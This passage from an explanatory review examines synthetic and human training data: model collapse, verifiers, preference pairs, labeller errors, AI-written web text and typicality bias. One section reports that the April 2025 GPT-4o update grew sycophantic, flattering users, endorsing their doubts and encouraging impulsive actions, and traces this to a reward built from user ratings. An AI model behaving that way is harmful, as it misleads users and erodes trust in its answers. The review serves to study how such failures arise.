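Suppose $\sigma^2 = c^2 = 1$, $d = 100$ and 10% of the data is synthetic. The error is about 0.02 with 10,000 examples and about 0.01 with a million. With real data alone, it would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001. If only 1% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, which hardly matters with 10,000 examples but doubles the error with a million. So in this theory, a tiny synthetic share does harm only when the dataset is large enough that the model would otherwise be very accurate. Giving synthetic examples less weight solves the problem only if their weight falls to zero as the dataset grows.

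Small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits stopped improving when the mixture contained synthetic labels. The evidence that language models also stop improving is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on simple stories and found that even moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expect the improvement to stop eventually.

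The three results are compatible once their assumptions are side by side.

| Result | Errors in the synthetic data | Meaning of success |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | They shrink as the model that generates the data returns to its best state | The model returns to the best one of its type |
| *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* | Random noise, which matters less when each round has more examples | The error stays below a fixed limit |
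| Dohmatob and colleagues | A systematic error, which more data does not reduce | More data keeps helping as much as real data would |

A distribution error, such as the badly rendered limbs in Cheng and colleagues' videos, is systematic, so the pessimistic formula is the closest match if a model is trained to imitate those videos. The formula doesn't carry over to preference pairs, because a fault that both videos share cancels out when they are compared. DPO would therefore neither correct the fault nor directly teach it.

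### Several models and conflicting users

In practice, training data often contains the output of several models. Zhang and colleagues analysed two models that each train on real data, their own samples and the other's samples, with users selecting some of the samples. They prove that if real data makes up more than a certain share of both training sets, the two models settle at a single stable point. The threshold depends on how strongly the models respond to changes in their data, so no single percentage applies in general. Above the threshold, each model's average reward differs from what real data alone would give by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share.

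Selection by users can still make matters worse at that stable point. If $J$ is a model's average reward there and $h$ is the share of user-selected samples in its data, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h} = \frac{1}{1-h}\,\big\langle \nabla J,\; S\,u\big\rangle$$

The vector $u$ is the direction in which the selected samples alone would push the model, and $\nabla J$ is the direction that raises the reward fastest. The matrix $S$ describes how the models' reactions to each other change the size and direction of that push. If the product is negative, more selection lowers the reward. For an isolated model, selection that follows the users' reward has a positive effect.

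The paper's example of a reversal uses a text model and an image model, each described by two numbers. With the values it gives, part of the models' reaction to each other grows by a factor of 1.64 with every exchange, so retraining would never reach the stable point. With weaker reactions, the same reversal can occur in a loop that does settle, but those reactions are still stronger than the paper's convergence proof allows.

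Suppose users of the text model want more of trait A, and each round their choices raise A by 0.1 and lower trait B by 0.1. The text model copies the image model's traits and adds this change. The image model then learns from the text model. Its new level of A is half the text model's B, and its new level of B is half the text model's A plus 0.6 times the text model's B. If everything starts at zero, the text model's A is 0.1 after the first round, returns to about zero by the seventh, and settles near −0.07. A falls after the first round because the users' choices also lower B, and the image model's A depends on the text model's B.

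In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues paired one image generator with simulated users who preferred warm colours and another with users who preferred cool ones. Each round used 8,000 images per generator, half real and half selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm generator's data. Its reward rose in the settings where no more than 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool generator, but fell in one setting where that share was larger. The additions reduced the share of real images from 50% to 40% in every setting, so this alone can't explain why the reward rose in some settings and fell in another.

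"More human curation" therefore included more material from a generator whose users wanted the opposite. The experiment also used a colour formula in place of real people. The result is a reason to check whose preferences a dataset reflects, but it gives no reason to expect that careful selection for a model's own users would usually backfire.

Testing a model only on its own task may miss the influence of another model. In a further experiment, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained entirely on material from the other's task. Their scores barely changed on their own tasks but rose on the other task's inputs.

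### What a verifier contributes

Developers can also check generated data with a verifier instead of adding real data. The verifier may be a person, another model, a program that tests code or a proof checker. It only has to recognise a good answer, not write one, and its checks add information that the generator lacked.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how often a verifier could find an accurate answer among a model's candidates. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. Its usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model often failed to identify accurate answers it had produced.

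Their theory gives a condition for a verifier to be good enough. Let $q$ be the generator's error rate, $\phi$ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct answer and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Training on the kept answers succeeds if

$$(1-q)\,\phi > q\,\psi$$

Correct answers must outnumber wrong ones after the verifier filters them. If a generator is wrong 80% of the time and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct answers, it must keep fewer than 22.5% of the wrong ones. The trained model becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and always wrong above it. This sharp jump comes from assuming unlimited data and only two possible labels.

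In practice, a less accurate verifier was enough in the eigenvalue task. Without checking, a model trained on even 10 million generated examples, 50 times the original dataset, was worse than the generator. A perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model began to beat the generator when the verifier kept every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. If the generator was right a fifth of the time, about two thirds of the kept answers were still wrong. Many of these were presumably close to correct, and a model can still learn something about eigenvalues from such answers.

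### The limits of the verifier's knowledge

Feng and colleagues next fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a large set of news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on these scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites such results as evidence that verified synthetic data can sometimes outperform a full human dataset. But this check required a human summary of every article, so it saved no human writing. The final test also measured shared words, which the selection had favoured.

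Without the human summaries, Llama-3 was hardly better than chance as a verifier of Llama-2's output, even though it wrote better summaries. Llama-2 did better when it kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 chose easy examples and that the additional articles gave it new information. Developers therefore need to test a verifier on the generator's output rather than judge it by how well it writes.

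A verifier can also be accurate enough to help at first but not accurate enough for a long loop. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, modelled one with mistaken beliefs, again in linear regression. It accepts an example with inputs $x$ and label $y$ if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the verifier's estimate of the correct weights, $r$ sets how far an example may depart from it and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Filtering reduces the random error in the next model but biases it towards $\theta_c$. After many rounds the model converges to $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is correct. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model converges but not the weights it converges to.

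Suppose the true weight is 1.0, the verifier's estimate is 1.1 and the model starts at 0.6. With ample synthetic data, the model's error shrinks from 0.4 to zero as its weight rises, then grows towards 0.1 as the weight approaches 1.1. A model that started at 1.05 would get worse from the beginning. Early gains therefore don't guarantee that further rounds with the same verifier will help.

Yi and colleagues tested the process on an image model that began with only 500 images of handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier, its digits looked comparable to those of a model trained on the full set of 60,000 images. Without a verifier, the digits degraded badly and lost their variety. How much real data this saves depends on how much was used to build the verifier.

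### From filtered examples to preference pairs

The condition on kept answers applies to imitation, and a verifier that barely meets it may be much more useful for making pairs. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Only 53% of passing answers are correct, so fine-tuning on them would teach the model many mistakes. But 97% of failing answers are wrong. Pairing a passing answer as the chosen one with a failing answer as the rejected one gives the following results.

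| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 51.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 45.6% |
| Correct | Correct | 1.6% |
| Wrong | Correct | 1.4% |

Among the pairs that contrast a correct answer with a wrong one, 97% have the right order. Most of the other pairs compare two wrong answers. These may be harmless if the verifier's errors are random, but if it always accepts the same kind of mistake, training on them will make that mistake more common. A person could improve this dataset most efficiently by checking only the chosen answers, since nearly all the rejected ones are wrong.

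### Where to spend human effort

An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit of information, while an edit can add a fact that appears in none of the samples. When Meta prepared preference data for Llama 3's vision features in 2024, annotators could edit the chosen answers. Meta also created rejected answers by deliberately putting errors into good ones. Such a pair needs no judge if the original is sound, because its maker knows which answer contains the error. But a model learns little from the pair if it would never make that error, and the same is true of recorded clips that researchers damage on purpose.

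Developers can also send difficult comparisons to people and leave the rest to a model. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and the budget covers 2,000 human labels. On the easy 80% of pairs, the model labels 90% correctly and people label 95% correctly. On the difficult 20%, the model labels 60% correctly and people label 80% correctly.

| Who labels the pairs | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| The model labels everything | 84.0% |
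| People label 2,000 pairs chosen at random | 85.6% |
| People label the 2,000 difficult pairs | 88.0% |

For the same cost, choosing the right pairs gives two and a half times the improvement, but it is hard to know which pairs these are. Disagreement between successive versions of a model, which CREAM uses to weaken doubtful labels, could help to find them. It would miss errors that every version shares, and such consistent errors did the most damage in Wei and Zhang's experiment. Some human labels should therefore go to randomly chosen pairs, including ones on which the versions agree.

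When people and models curate a dataset together, the order in which they work affects which errors people can catch. For RealDPO's dataset, people checked only the clips that a model had kept. This saves human time and lets people catch bad clips that the model missed, but they can't restore good clips that it wrongly removed unless they also inspect a sample of the rejects. If the model tends to discard unusual movements, the finished dataset will lack them even though a person approved every clip.

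Few studies have directly measured how much real data or human checking preference pairs need. In the RDPO video study, one human label had about the same effect as eight automatic ones. West-of-N's self-labelled pairs could substitute for about half of a human dataset.

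## Is data from people a sound reference?

Real examples and human labels are worth paying for only if they are accurate enough to correct a model. "Real data" can mean works that people made, such as articles and photographs, or people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. It can also mean users' edits, replies and ratings in response to a model's output. Each kind has its own errors, and some supposedly human data now comes from models.

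### Photographs and human writing

A real photograph can be the wrong answer to a prompt. In RealDPO, a model wrote the captions for the recorded clips. If such a model captions a photograph of two cups as "three cups on a table", the photograph becomes the chosen answer to that prompt. DPO then pushes the generator away from its own picture, even if that picture shows three cups. Text written by people can also be wrong, and the falsehoods in the TruthfulQA test are common because people believe them and write them down.

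People also don't always prefer human work. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants read notes by a person and by an AI that pointed out ableist language, explained it and corrected it. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's notes, 23.4% preferred the person's and 32.7% had no preference. The researchers attribute the AI's lead to the style and structure of its notes. A real-positive pair built from these notes would have contradicted the preferences of more participants than it matched.

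Websites add a further distortion because people choose what to upload and promote. Suppose photographers take equal numbers of pictures of sunsets and grey skies, but upload 10% of the sunsets and 2% of the grey skies. Sunsets then make up 83% of the collection. Every picture is real, but a model that matches the collection will draw sunsets far more often than the photographers took them. Text collections have similar gaps. The Pew Research Center notes that Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training, probably contains too few pages from sites that require payment or a login.

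### How much "human" text comes from models

SPIN's supposedly human answers came from ChatGPT, and text from the open web can no longer be assumed to be human-written either. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

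The estimate corrects for errors made by AI-text detectors. It was lowest, at 11.6%, for pages on the few hundred sites most central to the web's network of links, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. It was 27.5% on the least central sites, including those of small businesses and local clubs. Collecting text only from prominent sites therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

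*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of AI authorship on only 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The team used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, Open Pangram, but did not correct for its errors. Language can't explain the lower figure, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Missed AI pages could explain the whole gap only if Open Pangram caught about 39% of AI pages, assuming that it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages. The two teams also counted pages differently, so the true figure is uncertain.

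Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of web pages published after ChatGPT's release. This figure covers only the 10% to 15% of pages that have a publication date in their code. Developers can avoid most AI text by using pages from before late 2022, but those pages contain nothing about later events.

Paying people to write new text doesn't guarantee human text either. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms that recruit paid participants, in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting to using AI. They couldn't confirm for certain who had used AI, but the difference is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

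Some AI-written text from crowdworkers probably reaches training sets. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had paid crowdworkers to write free-text answers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and six of the 44 had kept such answers without treating them differently. One goal for 38 of the 100 was to train machine-learning models.

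### When people disagree

These surveys asked for written answers, whereas a preference label takes one click, which can be worthless even if no AI was involved. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67.4% of the flagged participants passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the rest. Every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly, so some participants may have used AI for the writing and clicked through the other questions carelessly. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

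Careless clicks weaken a preference without reversing it. Suppose attentive people would prefer one answer 90% of the time. If half of the labellers click at random, that answer wins only 70% of the time, and the score difference under the Bradley-Terry model falls from 2.2 to 0.85. Developers need more labels to detect the smaller difference.

Careful people disagree too. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), six annotators with graduate-level education judged which of two images better matched a description, over 900 examples. Agreement between most of them was only moderate to substantial, although they had instructions to ignore everything except the match. Two of Xu and Malkin's raters scored survey answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 on whether AI had written an answer but only 0.47 on how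 detailed it was.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked mouse movements while people chose between two responses. The annotators re-read a response in about half of the trials but rarely went back to the prompt, which makes it easy to miss a broken instruction. Re-reading went with higher agreement, and long reading times with lower agreement. Hard pairs may cause both the long reading and the disagreement, so making people read faster wouldn't necessarily help.

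A 70–30 split in labels can come from carelessness, a close call, or two groups with different values, for example in different countries. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score difference. Collecting more labels reduces chance errors, but developers can't tell which explanation is right unless they also record who chose what.

### Why raters favour familiar text

Collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias that most raters share. One such bias is a preference for answers that agree with the rater, which can make a model sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Another is typicality bias. People tend to like familiar text that is easy to process, so they may choose the more conventional of two equally good answers.

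Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the score that raters give, apart from random noise, as

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $u$ is the answer's real usefulness, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The second term measures how typical the answer is by its probability under a language model before preference tuning. To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating and found that raters tended to consider the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

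If this score replaces the reward in DPO's ideal solution, the result is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

When $\alpha = 1$ and the answers are equally useful, this is the formula for a model that rewards itself for its own most probable answers. Human labels can therefore reinforce a model's tendencies as its own labels do, though more weakly if $\alpha$ is smaller.

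Suppose a model tells three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and $\alpha/\beta = 0.5$. After one round of training on human choices, the shares are 58%, 27% and 15%. If people label fresh samples each round and the newly trained model becomes the next reference, the shares after four rounds are 78%, 17% and 5%. The model has lost most of its variety without becoming funnier, even though the raters chose sincerely in every round.

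The measured values of $\alpha$ don't show how strong this effect is in practice, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, putting $\alpha = 0.57$ into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, but correcting for length in a 100-token answer reduces it to about 1.06. Even an exponent that small can matter, because long answers often differ enormously in probability.

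The estimate may also partly reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing tends to be predictable. Improbable text is often defective, according to research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), although generated text also gets worse when it is too probable.

Preference tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied answers than the human ones they should match. It also cites evidence that the largest loss of variety occurs during SFT in some model families and during DPO in others. Clichés can come from training data as well as from raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock story pattern, "Elias/lighthouse", to 3,053 stories in a model's post-training data.

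Some of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse without retraining.

### Learning from edits and replies

User traces take little extra effort to collect because people produce them while doing something else. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) uses simulated users to study both fine-tuning on corrected drafts and pairing those drafts with the originals.

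An edit can add a fact that the model could not have known, which is a danger as well as an advantage. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that over 45% contained at least one addition or change that the model's input didn't support. For example, a doctor may correctly add a laboratory result that wasn't in the input, but a model that learns to imitate this edit learns to invent laboratory results.

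To test this, the team had three open models summarise hospital stays from a public dataset. GPT-5.5 then edited the summaries to match the ones that clinicians had written. Fine-tuning on all the edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' on several measures, but also increased unsupported content. When the team removed edits that were unsupported or reflected personal style before fine-tuning, the models kept much of the improvement and stayed largely faithful to their input. The edits were simulated, so the test leaves out the mistakes and haste of real ones.

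Users also reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the reply without turning it into a label or a preference pair. Suppose a user asks for "YES or NO only", the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. The training signal for the token at position $i$ is

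$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability without the complaint and $q_i$ is its probability with it. Tokens that become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, such as the unwanted explanation, get a negative signal. Training then makes them less likely from the start.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations between users and older GPT models. The table gives scores before and after training.

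| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

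The improvements are modest, except for the smaller Qwen model's gain on AlpacaEval. The method also depends on how the model interprets the user's reply. If a user wrongly objects to a correct answer and the model tends to give in, training will teach it to give the wrong answer even when no one objects.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had mixed results with a similar source. Using what users said, as well as whether they sounded satisfied, helped on the short questions of MT-Bench but not on the longer, more complex questions of WildBench.

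### The GPT-4o update

Ratings are easier to use than replies because they are already scores. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

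A new reward can have this effect even if no one changes the old one. Suppose the main reward scores an honest correction one point above flattery, and user ratings score flattery 1.5 points above the correction. The correction leads by 0.5 points if ratings make up 20% of the total, but flattery leads by 0.25 points if they make up 50%.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, but none tested specifically for sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials are based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they can share the bias of the reward they are meant to check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

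OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. But the case shows that a model can develop a habit that the company, and presumably many of the people giving ratings, didn't want, while it is being trained on real people's judgements of its own samples.

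### Are human errors independent of the model's?

Defenders of human data can reply that people at least make different mistakes than the generator does. This matters because independent errors cancel when developers combine several judgements. Suppose each labeller is wrong on 20% of pairs. These errors could all be independent, or every labeller could get the same 10% of pairs wrong and make the remaining errors independently.

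| Labellers per pair | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% |

When people make the same errors, hiring more of them stops helping once the error rate falls to 10%. Adding a model judge that gets the same pairs wrong has the same limit.

Errors in data from people are most plausibly independent of the model when those people had evidence that the model lacked, for example because they ran the code or looked up the source. Errors in recorded video are also plausibly independent, because cameras blur fast movement and compress fine detail but don't add a leg to a runner, as a video model might. Slips and careless clicks are mostly independent of the model too.

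Data from people is not a sound reference when labellers copy their answers from a chatbot, or when the "human" text came from one. Typicality bias, people's preference for familiar text, is a problem even if no AI is involved, because the human error then depends directly on what a language model finds probable. Research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* suggests that model judges also favour text they find easy to predict. Human and model labels may therefore agree on a conventional answer because they share a bias, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is better.

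A human bias that does not depend on the generator, such as a constant preference for flattery, can still compound over repeated rounds of training.

Developers can measure how much the errors of people and a model judge overlap on pairs with a known right answer. If people are wrong on 20% of these pairs and the model judge is wrong on 30%, independent errors would overlap on 6% of the pairs. If both are wrong on the same 15%, the model judge also makes three quarters of the mistakes that people make.
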